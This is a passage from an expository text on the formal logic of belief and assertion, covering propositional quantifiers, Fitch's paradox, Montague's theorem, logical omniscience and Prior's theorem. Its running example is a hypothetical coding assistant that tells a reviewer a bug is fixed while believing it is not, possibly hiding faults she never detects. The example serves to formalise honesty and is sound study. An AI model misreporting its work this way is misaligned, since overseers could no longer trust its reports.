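We can express the prediction by replacing worlds at a single moment with whole histories and adding an operator G, which means "now and at every later time". The formula B(G¬Bd | d) is true if, in all the most plausible histories where Sally is deceiving the speaker, the speaker does not believe it now or at any later time. Both speakers in the probability table find it most plausible that Sally is honest. But the one who thinks she is clever finds undetected deception more plausible than detected deception, and the other finds it less plausible. So B(G¬Bd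 | d) is true only of the speaker who thinks she is clever, although B(¬Bd | d) is true of both.

A reviewer of the coding assistant's work has the same need. If h stands for "the repair contains a hidden fault", B(¬Bh | h) is true whenever she doesn't already believe h, even if she expects tomorrow's tests to expose any fault. B(G¬Bh | h) expresses the more worrying belief that, if there were a hidden fault, she would never come to believe there was one. To express that no test she could run would reveal the fault, she needs more than G, which covers only what happens in each history, not what would have happened if she had run other tests.

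## What second-order logic adds: quantifying over propositions

"If Sally is deceiving me, I do not believe it" is about one particular proposition, whereas "Not everything it tells us is what it believes" is general. The second sentence doesn't mention the bug or the tests, and we can accept it without being able to name anything that the assistant said but didn't believe. To formalise it, we need a quantifier over whatever an agent might say or believe. Second-order logic has such a quantifier but no belief operator, so we have to combine the quantifier with A and B.

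### Variables for sentences

First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", has variables for individuals, as in "every x that is a planet is round". Second-order logic adds variables for predicates such as "is round". A predicate has places for names, one in "is round" and two in "is larger than". A predicate with no places is already a complete sentence, so *Propositional Quantifiers* (Fritz 2023) treats quantifiers over sentences as the zero-place case of second-order quantification. We can read ∀p as "for every proposition p" and ∃p as "for some proposition p".

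These quantifiers add nothing to elementary logic on their own. Suppose φ(p) combines p with other sentences using only "not", "and", "or" and "if". The truth value of φ(p) then depends only on whether p is true or false. If ⊤ is a sentence that is always true and ⊥ is one that is always false, two cases are enough:

∀p φ(p) is equivalent to φ(⊤) ∧ φ(⊥).

For example, ∀p(p → f) means that every proposition materially implies that the bug is fixed. It reduces to (⊤ → f) ∧ (⊥ → f). The right half is always true and the left half is equivalent to f, so the whole formula is equivalent to f.

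The reduction fails when φ contains B, because B is not truth-functional and the quantifier therefore has more than two cases to cover. The reduction would turn ∀p(Bp → p), "everything it believes is true", into (B⊤ → ⊤) ∧ (B⊥ → ⊥). The left half is always true, and the right half is true for any agent that satisfies KD45, because such an agent never believes ⊥. Every such agent would then have only true beliefs. But in the original two-world model, where the bug is fixed only at w₁ and only w₂ is open, the assistant is consistent at w₁ and still wrong about the bug.

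Logicians count expressions that apply to predicates as third-order. B is strictly one of these, because it applies to sentences, which are zero-place predicates. These formulas therefore need second-order quantifiers and a few third-order constants, but not the rest of third-order logic, such as quantifiers over operators. Fritz recommends working in such fragments where they are strong enough, because the full system is often much harder to handle.

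### Formulas for honesty and accuracy

| English | Formula |
|---|---|
| Everything it believes is true | ∀p(Bp → p) |
| It asserts only what it believes | ∀p(Ap → Bp) |
| Not everything it tells us is what it believes | ∃p(Ap ∧ ¬Bp) |
| It asserts something it disbelieves | ∃p(Ap ∧ B¬p) |
| There is something on which it has no view | ∃p(¬Bp ∧ ¬B¬p) |

The running example, Af ∧ B¬f, implies ∃p(Ap ∧ B¬p), because f is one such p. By axiom D, an agent that asserts something it disbelieves also asserts something it does not believe. The converse fails because the assistant may satisfy ∃p(Ap ∧ ¬Bp) without satisfying ∃p(Ap ∧ B¬p) if it describes a file that it never opened and has no view about. Philosophers distinguish more kinds of dishonest assertion than these two formulas capture.

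An assistant that asserts nothing satisfies ∀p(Ap → Bp), so the formula for honesty does not require it to be helpful. An honest assistant can also assert something false if it has a false belief. If its beliefs are accurate as well, everything it asserts is true, because ∀p(Ap → Bp) and ∀p(Bp → p) together imply ∀p(Ap → p). But an assistant can also assert only truths while being both dishonest and mistaken. For example, its only assertion at w₁ might be "the bug is fixed", which is true there but which the assistant disbelieves.

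Logicians can express some generality without quantifiers by using a schema, as in axiom T, where Kp → p holds whatever sentence replaces p. Belardinelli, van der Hoek and Kuijer (2018), in *Second-order Propositional Modal Logic*, point out two limits of this method. An axiom holds at every world of a model, so if we adopt Bp → p as an axiom for the assistant, everyone else in the model automatically knows that its beliefs are true. And we can't put a whole schema inside a longer sentence. With a quantifier, we can write that all the assistant's beliefs are true but the reviewer doesn't know this. If K stands for the reviewer's knowledge, the formula is:

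∀p(Bp → p) ∧ ¬K∀p(Bp → p)

Quantifiers also let us compare what agents know. If K₁p means that agent 1 knows p, then ∀p(K₁p → K₂p) means that agent 2 knows everything agent 1 knows. Belardinelli and colleagues use the formula ∀p(K₃p → ∃q(K₁q ∧ K₂(q → p))) to express that agent 3 knows only what the other two could work out by pooling their knowledge. For every p that agent 3 knows, agent 1 knows some q, and agent 2 knows that q implies p.

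### What first-order logic would need

First-order logic, which is better understood, can also quantify over the things an agent believes if we treat them as individuals. We write Bel(x) for "the assistant believes x", so "It believes something" is ∃x Bel(x). To translate "everything it believes is true", we need a truth predicate, as in ∀x(Bel(x) → True(x)). We can't write ∀x(Bel(x) → x), because x stands in for a name and → must have a sentence on each side.

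We also need names for what sentences express. "The assistant believes that the bug is fixed" should imply that the assistant believes something. To derive this, we have to turn the sentence f into a name, [f], that can take the place of x. Every that-clause now has two forms, a sentence and a name, and the truth predicate turns the name back into a sentence. Frank Ramsey argued in the 1920s that we need the word "true" here only because of a peculiarity of English. With a variable for sentences, we can write that for every p, if someone believes p, then p.

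Fritz raises several problems about what [f] could name. If it names the sentence f, then the believer must stand in some relation to an English sentence. In Fritz's example, Kushim believes that barley is a grain but might know no English. Alfred Tarski also showed that a truth predicate for sentences cannot satisfy every instance of "True([f]) if and only if f" unless we restrict classical logic.

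If [f] instead names the proposition that f expresses, Kushim's ignorance of English no longer matters. But the theory then implies that an object exists for every sentence, because [f] = [f] implies that something is identical to [f]. The logical vocabulary also has to double. The sign ¬ applies to sentences, so to express "everything has a negation", we need a second negation sign for names. We could use the truth predicate instead, but only if the negation of a proposition is the same as the proposition that it isn't true. With sentence variables and an identity operator, we can write ∀p∃q(q = ¬p).

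Fritz doesn't regard these complications as decisive, and some philosophers defend the first-order approach. But sentence variables are simpler here, and they avoid an ambiguity in English. People can believe a messenger as well as a proposition, so "everything Kushim believes is true" might seem to imply that if Kushim believes the messenger, the messenger is true. The formula ∀p(Bp → p) has no such instance, because "the messenger" is not a sentence.

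### The knowability paradox

We can replace p with any sentence, including one that contains operators. This substitution is the crucial step in the knowability paradox, which Alonzo Church discovered in 1945 while refereeing a paper by Frederic Fitch. Fitch published the argument in 1963.

The argument starts from the claim that every truth can be known, ∀p(p → ◇Kp), where K means "someone knows that" and ◇ means "it is possible that".

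1. Suppose that some p is true but unknown, so that p ∧ ¬Kp is true.
2. Put this whole sentence in place of p in the opening claim. Since it is true, it can be known, so ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
3. Anyone who knew p ∧ ¬Kp would know p and would also know ¬Kp. By axiom T, ¬Kp would then be true, so nobody would know p. This is a contradiction, so K(p ∧ ¬Kp) is impossible.
4. Steps 2 and 3 conflict, so no truth is unknown, and ∀p(p → Kp).

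So if every truth can be known, every truth is already known. The problem comes from Moore's sentence, with "know" in place of "believe". A reviewer could make the same mistake by claiming that she could come to know any truth about the repair. If the bug is fixed and she doesn't know it, then "the bug is fixed and I don't know it" is a truth she can't know.

### Quantifiers over sets of worlds

In possible-worlds models, a sentence corresponds to the set of worlds where it is true. The formula ∀pφ is true at a world if φ is true there whichever set of worlds we assign to p. We can therefore translate the whole language into monadic second-order logic, where x and y stand for worlds and P stands for sets of worlds. We translate each formula relative to a world x as follows.

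- p becomes P(x), meaning that x belongs to the set P.
- Negations and conditionals stay as they are.
- Bφ becomes ∀y(R(x, y) → φ′), where φ′ is the translation of φ relative to y.
- ∀pφ becomes ∀P followed by the translation of φ.

Applied to "everything it believes is true", ∀p(Bp → p), the translation gives:

∀P(∀y(R(x, y) → P(y)) → P(x))

In words, every set that contains all the worlds open from x also contains x. The smallest such set is the set of worlds open from x, so the formula is true at x exactly when x is open from itself. We can check this in the two-world model, which has only four sets of worlds. The table evaluates the formula at w₁, from which only w₂ is open.

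| Set P | Example of a sentence | Believed at w₁ | True at w₁ | Bp → p at w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no worlds | f ∧ ¬f | no | no | true |
| w₁ only | f | no | yes | true |
| w₂ only | ¬f | yes | no | **false** |
| w₁ and w₂ | t | yes | yes | true |

The third row makes ∀p(Bp → p) false at w₁. The formula is true at w₂ because w₂ is open from itself. The formula for having no view on something, ∃p(¬Bp ∧ ¬B¬p), is false at both worlds because it requires at least two open worlds. Belardinelli and van der Hoek make the corresponding observation about knowledge in *Epistemic Quantified Boolean Logic*.

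The quantifier can range over only some sets of worlds. Belardinelli and colleagues let each model specify which sets count as propositions, such as those relevant to a problem or those that an agent has the concepts to grasp. In their example, Alice looks at a blue object that seems green because of the light, and she falsely believes that it is green. Bob, whose culture has a single concept for green and blue, looks at the same object and correctly believes that it is "green/blue". "Everything this person believes is true" can therefore hold for Bob but not for Alice, even if they both consider the same worlds possible.

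Such restrictions would be useful for assessing an assistant. Suppose someone required it to assert everything it believes, ∀p(Bp → Ap). In a model with ten worlds, only one of which is open, the assistant believes all 512 sets that contain the open world, so it would have to assert them all. The requirement is reasonable only if p is restricted to matters the user cares about.

### The position of the quantifier

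Suppose the assistant reports that the login bug is fixed and that the upload bug is fixed. A combined test then fails, so the reviewer knows that at least one of the bugs is still there, but not which one. Let K stand for the reviewer's knowledge. The sentence "she knows that it asserted something false" has two readings.

- K∃p(Ap ∧ ¬p): she knows that something it asserted is false. This is true.
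- ∃pK(Ap ∧ ¬p): there is something it asserted that she knows to be false. This is false, because either report might be correct.

Philosophers call these the *de dicto* and *de re* readings. The *de re* reading implies the *de dicto* one, but not vice versa. Belardinelli and colleagues give a similar pair in which one agent knows that a second knows something a third doesn't, but the first agent can't identify what it is.

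They also use the universal quantifier to describe a contrast. Someone might know that another agent is a perfect reasoner with perfect information, and so know that all of its beliefs are true, K∀p(Bp → p). Or they might have verified the agent's beliefs one at a time, ∀pK(Bp → p), perhaps without knowing that the list was complete. The models that Belardinelli and colleagues use can't separate these two situations, though they seem different. Both K∀pφ and ∀pKφ require φ to be true at every world that the knower leaves open, for every set in the domain, because the same sets are available at every world. The step from ∀pKφ to K∀pφ is a version of the Barcan formula, which Fritz shows is valid in all models that have an accessibility relation and let the quantifier range over every set of worlds.

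### Believing that all one's beliefs are true

The same thing happens when agents consider their own beliefs. ∀pB(Bp → p) holds for every KD45 agent. If the agent believes p, it also believes the weaker claim Bp → p. If it doesn't believe p, then by negative introspection it believes ¬Bp, which also entails Bp → p. But B∀p(Bp → p) means the agent believes that *all* of its beliefs are true. Ding (2021), in *On the Logic of Belief and Propositional Quantification*, calls this principle Immod and argues that a logic of belief should not require it. KD45 idealises an agent's logic and introspection, but ideal logic and introspection give the agent no reason to think that its uncertain beliefs about the world are all correct.

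Yet Immod is valid in every possible-worlds model of KD45. Axiom 5 requires that if wRv and wRu, then vRu. If we take u to be v, every world v that is open from w is also open from itself, so whatever the agent believes at v is true at v. Since this holds in every world the agent leaves open at w, the agent believes at w that it has no false beliefs. At w₁, for instance, the assistant is wrong about the bug, but the only world open to it is w₂, where all its beliefs are true. Ding notes that restricting the domain of propositions, or letting it vary from world to world, doesn't remove the problem.

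With Immod, the reviewer can also identify a particular false belief when she knows only that the assistant has some false belief, K∃p(Bp ∧ ¬p). By Immod, the assistant believes that all its beliefs are true, and the reviewer knows that this belief is false, so ∃pK(Bp ∧ ¬p) is true as well. The *de dicto* and *de re* readings are therefore equivalent for false beliefs, although they differ for false assertions. Belardinelli and colleagues keep the readings distinct in their example by counting a set as a proposition only if it contains exactly one world, which excludes the proposition that all of the agent's beliefs are true.

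Ding illustrates the case against Immod with an agent who knows that someone has chosen a real number at random between 0 and 1. She believes exactly the propositions to which she gives probability 1. For each number a, she believes that the chosen number isn't a. But she doesn't believe that the chosen number differs from every number between 0 and 1, because that is impossible. So she shouldn't believe that all her beliefs are true. Possible-worlds models can't represent her, because her beliefs about the individual numbers together rule out every world.

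Ding represents her with algebras whose basic objects are propositions rather than worlds. The algebra orders propositions by logical strength, and ∀pφ is the conjunction of all instances of φ, even if there are infinitely many. In the simplest of these algebras, Ding represents the agent's beliefs as a set of propositions that meets three conditions.

- It includes the proposition that is always true and excludes the one that is always false.
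- If it includes a proposition, it includes everything that follows from it.
- If it includes two propositions, it includes their conjunction.

The last condition also implies that the agent believes the conjunction of any finite number of her beliefs, but not necessarily the conjunction of infinitely many. In the random-number example, ∀pB(Bp → p) is true and B∀p(Bp → p) is false. The agent even believes that at least one of her beliefs is false, without violating KD45.

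Ding's algebras validate a stronger form of positive introspection, ∀pBφ → B∀pBφ. If an agent believes every instance of φ, it also believes that it believes every instance. Ding finds this acceptable for ideal agents because their judgments about their own beliefs are infallible, so they can combine infinitely many of these judgments without risking an error. By contrast, combining infinitely many propositions with probability 1 can produce a falsehood. The logic of these algebras is KD45 with this stronger axiom and the ordinary rules for quantifiers. If we add Immod and an axiom that makes the algebra behave as if it consisted of sets of worlds, we get back the logic of the possible-worlds models.

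The algebras make a difference only when there are infinitely many propositions. If there are finitely many, ∀p(Bp → p) is a finite conjunction, and a KD45 agent believes each conjunct and therefore the whole conjunction. Ding's approach doesn't help with an assistant that has written 300 comments, believes each of them and expects one of them to be wrong. To represent that state, we would have to give up the principle that believing p and believing q implies believing p ∧ q, for example by taking belief to be a probability above some threshold.

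### Why assertion should not be closed under consequence

If A had the same possible-worlds clause as B, an assistant would assert everything that follows from what it asserts. A silent assistant would assert every logical truth, and one that contradicted itself would assert every sentence. An assistant that said "The bug is fixed" would also assert that the bug is fixed or the backup has failed. Fritz cites a similar example from Alf Ross, who observed in 1941 that an obligation to post a letter does not seem to imply an obligation to post it or burn it.

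Closure would also lead to wrong verdicts about honesty. Suppose the assistant is guessing about the cause of a crash, and writes "the parser is the only cause" in one comment and "the cache is the only cause" in another. It has no view on either claim, but it believes they can't both be true. If A were closed under consequence, the assistant would have asserted their conjunction, which it disbelieves. The formula ∃p(Ap ∧ B¬p) would then be true because of something the assistant never wrote, even though it disbelieves neither comment it did write.

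Neighbourhood models avoid this by replacing the accessibility relation for A with a list of sets of worlds for each world. Aφ is true at a world if the set of worlds where φ is true is on that world's list. Fritz describes such models as a way of representing operators that don't obey the usual closure principles. The list can contain two sets without containing their overlap, so asserting two things does not imply asserting their conjunction. But if two sentences are true in exactly the same worlds, an assistant that asserts one still asserts the other.

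### Decidability and complexity

A logic is decidable if a computer program can determine whether any given formula is valid, meaning true at every world of every model of the relevant kind. A weaker condition is having a complete proof system, one that eventually proves every valid formula. The table gives the results for languages with propositional quantifiers. The quantifiers range over all sets of worlds, except in Ding's case. S5 is the logic of an ideal knower, with axiom T and both forms of introspection.

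| Operators | Result |
|---|---|
| One KD45 believer, in possible-worlds models or Ding's algebras | decidable |
| One S5 knower | decidable |
| Two S5 knowers | as complex as full second-order logic, so no complete proof system |
| Two S5 knowers, where the second knows everything the first does | decidable |
| One operator in neighbourhood models with no further conditions | no complete proof system |

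The result for one believer depends on negative introspection (axiom 5). Fritz reports that every logic with a single possible-worlds operator satisfying this axiom is decidable in this sense. If we drop both introspection axioms and keep only D, the logic becomes as complex as full second-order logic. This makes it awkward to model a coding assistant, because negative introspection is the least plausible assumption about it.

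Aldo Antonelli and Richmond Thomason published the result for two S5 knowers in 2002. Since it assumes both operators obey S5, it doesn't directly settle the case of two KD45 believers. The decidability result in the fourth row doesn't automatically cover knowledge and belief in one agent either, because belief doesn't obey S5, even though the additional axiom there has the same form as Kp → Bp.

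The theorem about two knowers doesn't apply to A with B either, because A isn't closed under consequence. But the last row, on neighbourhood models, does apply to A. It rules out a complete proof system for formulas that contain only A, and a complete system for A and B together would have to prove all the valid ones. So if A obeys no special conditions and the quantifiers range over all sets of worlds, no proof system can capture all the valid principles connecting assertion and belief. Individual proofs are still possible, including the one above that honesty and accurate beliefs together imply true assertions.

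A complete proof system may be possible if the quantifiers range over fewer sets. Belardinelli and colleagues give complete systems for several agents in models with restricted domains, as long as the language has no operator for common knowledge. A proposition is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Assessing a particular assistant is usually easier than deciding whether a formula is valid, because the assessor only has to check whether the formula is true in one finite model. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete for their language, in which all the operators use accessibility relations. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Without quantifiers, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. With quantifiers, their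 algorithm can take time exponential in the length of the formula, but only polynomial in the size of the model if the model lists its propositions one by one. That list can be very long, since a model with 20 worlds has over a million sets of worlds. But to check ∀p(Ap → Bp) at one world, we only need to check whether the assistant believes each proposition it asserted there.

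## What a that-clause stands for: sentences, sets of worlds or finer contents

To find out whether an assistant believes everything it asserts, an assessor has to match its assertions with its beliefs. Suppose two users report the same bug, so it has two ticket numbers, 41 and 67, and the assistant hasn't connected them. It writes "bug 41 is fixed", but its internal state represents only "bug 67 is fixed" as true. If a that-clause stands for a sentence, nothing the assistant believes matches its assertion. If a that-clause stands for a set of possible worlds, the assertion matches the belief, at least on the common view that two names for one thing pick out the same thing in every world.

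### Sentences

The idea that agents believe sentences suits a system that stores text. *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) describes agents of this kind, such as a block-stacking robot that keeps a list of sentences like "the black block is on the floor" and plans its moves by deriving further sentences by logic. Such an agent can list one of two equivalent sentences without the other, so it need not believe everything that follows from its beliefs.

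An agent that plans also has to reason about what it doesn't know. Bolander's examples of such introspective beliefs range from "I do not know how to get from here to Skørping" to "I do not believe this very sentence". To store them, the agent needs the first-order approach's predicate Bel and names [f], where [f] now names the sentence f itself. Morreau and Kraus (1998) observe in *Syntactical treatments of propositional attitudes* that this approach attracts AI researchers, although results by Richard Montague and Richmond Thomason seem to show that it cannot work.

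### Montague's theorem

Both results use the method behind Alfred Tarski's theorem about truth predicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) explains the main tool, the diagonal lemma. In a theory that includes elementary arithmetic, we can number the sentences and use the numbers as their names. For any property the theory can express, there is then a sentence that is provably equivalent to the claim that this same sentence has the property. If we choose the property of not being known, we get a sentence λ such that

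λ ↔ ¬K[λ].

This is a formal version of "nobody knows this sentence". Montague proved in 1963 that four principles about K, read as "it is knowable that", are jointly inconsistent.

| Principle | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | K[p] → p | What is knowable is true |
| A2 | K[K[p] → p] | Each instance of A1 is knowable |
| A3 | K[p], if p is a theorem of arithmetic | The theorems of arithmetic are knowable |
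| A4 | K[p → q] → (K[p] → K[q]) | What follows from the knowable is knowable |

The proof takes seven steps.

1. K[λ] → λ, by A1.
2. λ → ¬K[λ], by the choice of λ.
3. K[λ] → ¬K[λ], from steps 1 and 2. A sentence that implies its own negation is false, so ¬K[λ].
4. λ, from step 3, because ¬K[λ] → λ by the choice of λ.
5. This proof of λ used only logic, the equivalence that defines λ, and step 1. Logic and the equivalence are knowable by A3, and step 1 is knowable by A2.
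6. K[λ], by applying A4 to each move in the proof.
7. Steps 3 and 6 contradict each other.

Three years earlier, David Kaplan and Montague had derived a contradiction from three assumptions about a single sentence, D, which is equivalent to K[¬D], "the agent knows that this sentence is false". de Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023) set out the assumptions in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria*. First, if the agent knows ¬D, then ¬D is true. Second, the agent knows that conditional. Third, if ¬D is derivable from the conditional and the agent knows the conditional, then the agent also knows ¬D. By the first assumption, D implies ¬D, so D is false. This derivation of ¬D uses only the conditional, so by the other two assumptions the agent knows ¬D, which makes D true. The agent doesn't have to know all the consequences of what it knows, only the result of this one short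 deduction.

### Thomason's version for belief

Thomason showed in 1980 that the problem also arises for belief, even though beliefs can be false. Cross (2001), in *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief*, summarises the result: given some plausible further conditions, an ideal believer with consistent beliefs cannot believe Robinson's arithmetic, a weak theory of addition and multiplication.

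To see why, let μ be a sentence equivalent to ¬Bel[μ]. Suppose the agent believes this equivalence, believes every consequence of its beliefs, and believes each instance of "if I believe p, then p". It can then go through steps 1 to 4 above with Bel in place of K, so it believes both ¬Bel[μ] and μ. Since it believes μ, by positive introspection it also believes Bel[μ], which contradicts its belief in ¬Bel[μ].

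All these assumptions about belief hold for the operator B in KD45, and the two-world model of the bug shows that KD45 is consistent. If we rewrite the same principles with a predicate of sentences and let the agent believe some arithmetic, they become inconsistent.

A coding assistant is not an ideal believer. Cross claims that a similar result holds without deductive closure or any other idealisation, but according to a correction notice, four lemmas and a theorem contain technical mistakes. The Kaplan–Montague argument is better evidence that limited reasoners aren't automatically exempt from such results.

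### Ways out

Almost everyone accepts that knowledge implies truth. De Vos and colleagues say the debate is about whether to allow sentences like D at all and whether knowledge is closed under deduction. They judge solutions by three criteria from Susan Haack. A solution should provide a consistent theory, give a reason for rejecting a principle other than that it leads to paradox, and block the closely related paradoxes without crippling reasoning we want to keep. Simply banning λ fails the second criterion.

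Provability logic offers an independent reason to reject A2. If K means "arithmetic proves that", then K[K[p] → p] implies K[p] by Löb's theorem, so A2 would make every sentence provable, including false ones. But knowledge differs from provability in arithmetic, since we can know that the tests failed by running them.

Bolander solves this by studying which sentences depend on which others. If we draw an arrow from each sentence to the sentences it is about, λ has an arrow to itself. Bolander uses the properties of these graphs to construct theories of introspective agents and prove them consistent.

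We could also go back to treating belief as an operator, so that B applies to a sentence and not to its name. The grammar alone then gives us no way to construct λ. But Perlis shows in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that operators are no safer than predicates when both languages have equal means of self-reference. Schwarz likewise argues in *Variations on a Montagovian theme* that the choice between operators and predicates matters little, and that we can avoid the results by taking the objects of belief to be sets of worlds.

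In the two-world model, a set of worlds that expresses λ's counterpart for belief would have to contain exactly the worlds where the assistant doesn't believe that set. But at w₂, the only open world, the assistant believes a set if and only if it contains w₂. None of the four sets qualifies, so there is no such proposition for the assistant to believe.

### Sets of worlds and logical omniscience

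Sets of worlds are also simple to work with. The negation of a proposition is the set of all other worlds, and the conjunction of two propositions is the overlap of their sets. The drawback is logical omniscience, which means that an agent believes every consequence of its beliefs. If p is true in every world the agent's beliefs leave open, and q is true in every world where p is true, then q is true in all those open worlds too. For the same reason, the agent cannot believe one of two equivalent sentences without believing the other.

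Arithmetic makes this especially clear. In an example from Tancredi and Sharvit (2022), in *Belief or consequences*, Mary writes on a test that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 and that 1 + 4 = 7. She has never heard of real or imaginary numbers. We can reasonably report that Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 5, since that is what her first answer amounts to, and also that she believes that 2 + 2 = 7. But we wouldn't say that she has any beliefs about iⁱ, where i is the square root of −1. (Surprisingly, iⁱ is a real number, about 0.208.)

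On the possible-worlds account, everyone believes that iⁱ is real, because arithmetical truths hold in every world. If Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4, which is true in no world, then no world is open for her. Every sentence is then trivially true in all her open worlds, so she believes everything, including that iⁱ is imaginary. KD45 cannot describe her, because its axiom D requires at least one open world.

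Defenders of the account say that it describes ideal agents, whom the rest of us should try to resemble. Berto (2022), in *Topics of Thought*, replies that this confuses an idealisation with a norm. "It is raining" implies "it is raining or there is life on Kepler-442b", but nobody ought to spend time drawing such conclusions. An idealisation can still be harmless if the agent has little to work out, but this one isn't harmless for a coding assistant. What a program does follows from its text, its input and the rules of the programming language, so an assistant that believed every consequence of these would never overlook a bug.

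### Structured propositions and topics

We need contents finer than sets of worlds to describe what Mary believes. Max Cresswell and Arnim von Stechow proposed in 1982 that a proposition is a list of a relation and the things it relates. Mary's first answer is then ⟨equals, 2 + 2, 1 + 4⟩. Since 1 + 4 is 5 in every world, we can replace 1 + 4 with 5 in the list, which explains why Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 5.

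Tancredi and Sharvit raise two problems. First, we have to forbid lists that treat a whole sentence as a single item, because "2 + 2 = 1 + 4" and "iⁱ is imaginary" are both false in every world and would count as the same item. Second, even with this ban, the theory cannot explain why Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 7, because 1 + 4 is not 7 in any world.

| Report about Mary | Intuitive verdict | Sets of worlds | Structured propositions, with the ban |
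|---|---|---|---|
| She believes that 2 + 2 = 5 | true | true | true |
| She believes that 2 + 2 = 7 | true | true | false |
| She believes that iⁱ is imaginary | false | true | false |
| She believes that iⁱ is real | false | true | false |

We could instead interpret the numerals as Mary does. For her, 1 + 4 and 7 are the same number, so the report about 7 becomes true. But then we can no longer assume that her 1 + 4 is 5, so we can't explain the report about 5.

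Berto keeps the sets of worlds but adds a topic, which is what the proposition is about. In a simple version, an agent believes p if p is true in all open worlds and the agent's beliefs already cover p's topic. Someone who believes that John is tall and handsome also believes that he is tall, because his being tall introduces no new topic. But someone who believes that it is raining need not believe that either it is raining or there is life on Kepler-442b.

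Critics disagree about whether this compromise keeps too little closure or too much. Saul Kripke defends full closure for knowledge, objecting that nobody can commit a "fallacy of logical deduction". Others ask why belief should be closed under any rule, since a distracted person might believe a conjunction without believing one of its halves. Berto answers that we fall short of logical omniscience for many reasons, and a theory can account for just one of them.

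Topics explain why Mary has no beliefs about iⁱ, but they account less well for her beliefs about sums. No world is compatible with her beliefs, so in the simple version she believes every arithmetical sentence whose topic her beliefs cover. If negation doesn't change a sentence's topic, she believes both that 2 + 2 = 7 and that 2 + 2 ≠ 7.

### What finer contents cost in higher-order logic

Propositional quantifiers belong to higher-order logic, which also has an identity sign that can stand between sentences. There, p = q means that for p to be the case just is for q to be the case. Lederman (2024), in *Higher-Order Metaphysics and Propositional Attitudes*, argues that ordinary belief reports conflict with a basic principle about identity, Atomic Congruence:

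If a = b, then Fa = Fb.

Here a and b can be names, sentences or expressions of other types, and F can be anything that combines with them. Lederman's example uses "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for the planet Venus. Plato may have believed that Hesperus is visible in the evening without believing that Phosphorus is. The argument is as follows.

1. Hesperus is Phosphorus.
2. The proposition that Hesperus is visible in the evening is identical to the proposition that Phosphorus is (by Atomic Congruence).
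3. For Plato to believe the one just is for him to believe the other (by Atomic Congruence again).
4. So Plato believed that Hesperus is visible in the evening if and only if he believed that Phosphorus is.

If we want contents fine enough to separate Plato's two beliefs, we have to reject step 2 or step 3, and with it Atomic Congruence. Lederman thinks this is a serious drawback. We can't translate all of higher-order logic into English, so our grasp of its formulas depends partly on the strength of its logical laws. Without Atomic Congruence, we also lose much of our evidence about when two propositions are identical.

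Another response keeps the principle but denies that belief relates people to the propositions that sentence variables stand for. Belief might instead relate people to sentences, for example. But belief reports are among the ordinary sentences that help to give the formulas their meaning, and this response disconnects the formulas from those reports. It also gives up a simple account of what people believe, which Arthur Prior, a pioneer of quantification over propositions, seems to have regarded as a main attraction of the approach.

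The remaining option is to insist that Plato did believe that Phosphorus is visible in the evening. This makes it hard to explain people's behaviour in terms of their beliefs. Lederman finds none of the three options attractive, but has wavered over how serious the second one's drawbacks are.

The ticket example has the same structure. If bugs 41 and 67 are the same bug, Atomic Congruence implies that an assistant that believes bug 67 is fixed also believes bug 41 is fixed. Anyone who uses ∀p(Ap → Bp) to test the assistant's honesty must either accept this consequence or adopt a weaker logic of identity.

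### Prior's theorem

Prior also found a strange consequence of applying propositional quantifiers to assertion. Let s be ∀p(Ap → ¬p), "everything the assistant asserts is false", and suppose the assistant asserts s.

1. Suppose s is true, so that every proposition the assistant asserts is false.
2. The assistant asserts s. If we put s in place of p, it follows that s is false.
3. The supposition in step 1 implies its own negation, so s is false.
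4. Because s is false, the assistant asserts something true, ∃p(Ap ∧ p).
5. This true proposition cannot be s. The assistant therefore asserts at least two propositions, one true and one false.

The traditional example is Epimenides, the Cretan who says that all Cretans are liars. Futility Closet's *Cretan Trouble* (2011) quotes Prior puzzling over how, if a Cretan asserts that Cretans never tell the truth, logic alone could guarantee that some Cretan has also asserted something else. Alonzo Church had raised the point in 1946.

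The proof is surprising because it assumes nothing about A, so it works equally well for "believes", "fears" or "dreams". Suppose the assistant's only output is "everything I assert is false". By the theorem, it cannot have asserted s and nothing else, even though whether it asserted anything else seems to be something we could settle by checking the logs.

A log of sentences can consist of that line alone. The theorem is about propositions, so one response is to accept it and deny that the line asserts s in these circumstances. Another is that a single utterance can assert several propositions, at least one of them true. In either case, we can't determine what was asserted from the text alone.

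Other responses block the proof at step 2 or step 3. Step 2 replaces p with a sentence that quantifies over all propositions. If we restrict the quantifier so that s is not one of its instances, the step fails. But the same restriction weakens the formula for honesty, ∀p(Ap → Bp), which may then no longer cover the assistant's general claims about its own assertions. Step 3 relies on classical logic. If some sentences lack a truth value, s could be one of them, and its implying its own negation wouldn't show that it is false. Finer contents don't block the proof, because it never replaces a sentence with an equivalent one.

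### Stacked reports

A that-clause can contain another belief report, as in "it believes that the user believes that the bug is fixed". If U stands for the user's beliefs, we can stack B and U just as we stacked two operators in BBf.

| English | Formula |
|---|---|
| It believes that the user believes the bug is fixed | BUf |
| It believes that the user lacks this belief | B¬Uf |
| It has no belief that the user believes this | ¬BUf |
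| It believes that the user is wrong to think the bug is fixed | B(¬f ∧ Uf) |

To evaluate BUf in a possible-worlds model, we check, for each world open for the assistant, whether f is true in all the worlds open for the user from there. In the two-world model, only w₂ is open for the assistant, and the bug is not fixed there. If only w₁ is open for the user from there, Uf is true at w₂, so the assistant believes that the user is mistaken. Neither Bf nor Uf follows from BUf, because the assistant may disagree with the user and may also be wrong about what the user believes. Whether a language model has such beliefs about its users has to be measured.

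Omniscience becomes a bigger problem when one belief report is embedded in another. An AI tutor should be able to believe that Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 7. But in a possible-worlds model, the tutor would then have to believe that Mary believes everything, so it couldn't find her mistake.

If belief is a relation to sentences, describing a belief about a belief requires a name inside a name, as in "the assistant believes [the user believes [f]]", and we have to decide whether [f] names a sentence in the user's language or the assistant's. Nesting beliefs also makes self-reference hard to avoid. Bolander points out that players who predict an opponent's strategy have to consider what the opponent predicts about them, so they indirectly reason about themselves. Similar loops can produce paradoxes, as when the front of a postcard says "the sentence on the back is true" and the back says "the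 sentence on the front is false".

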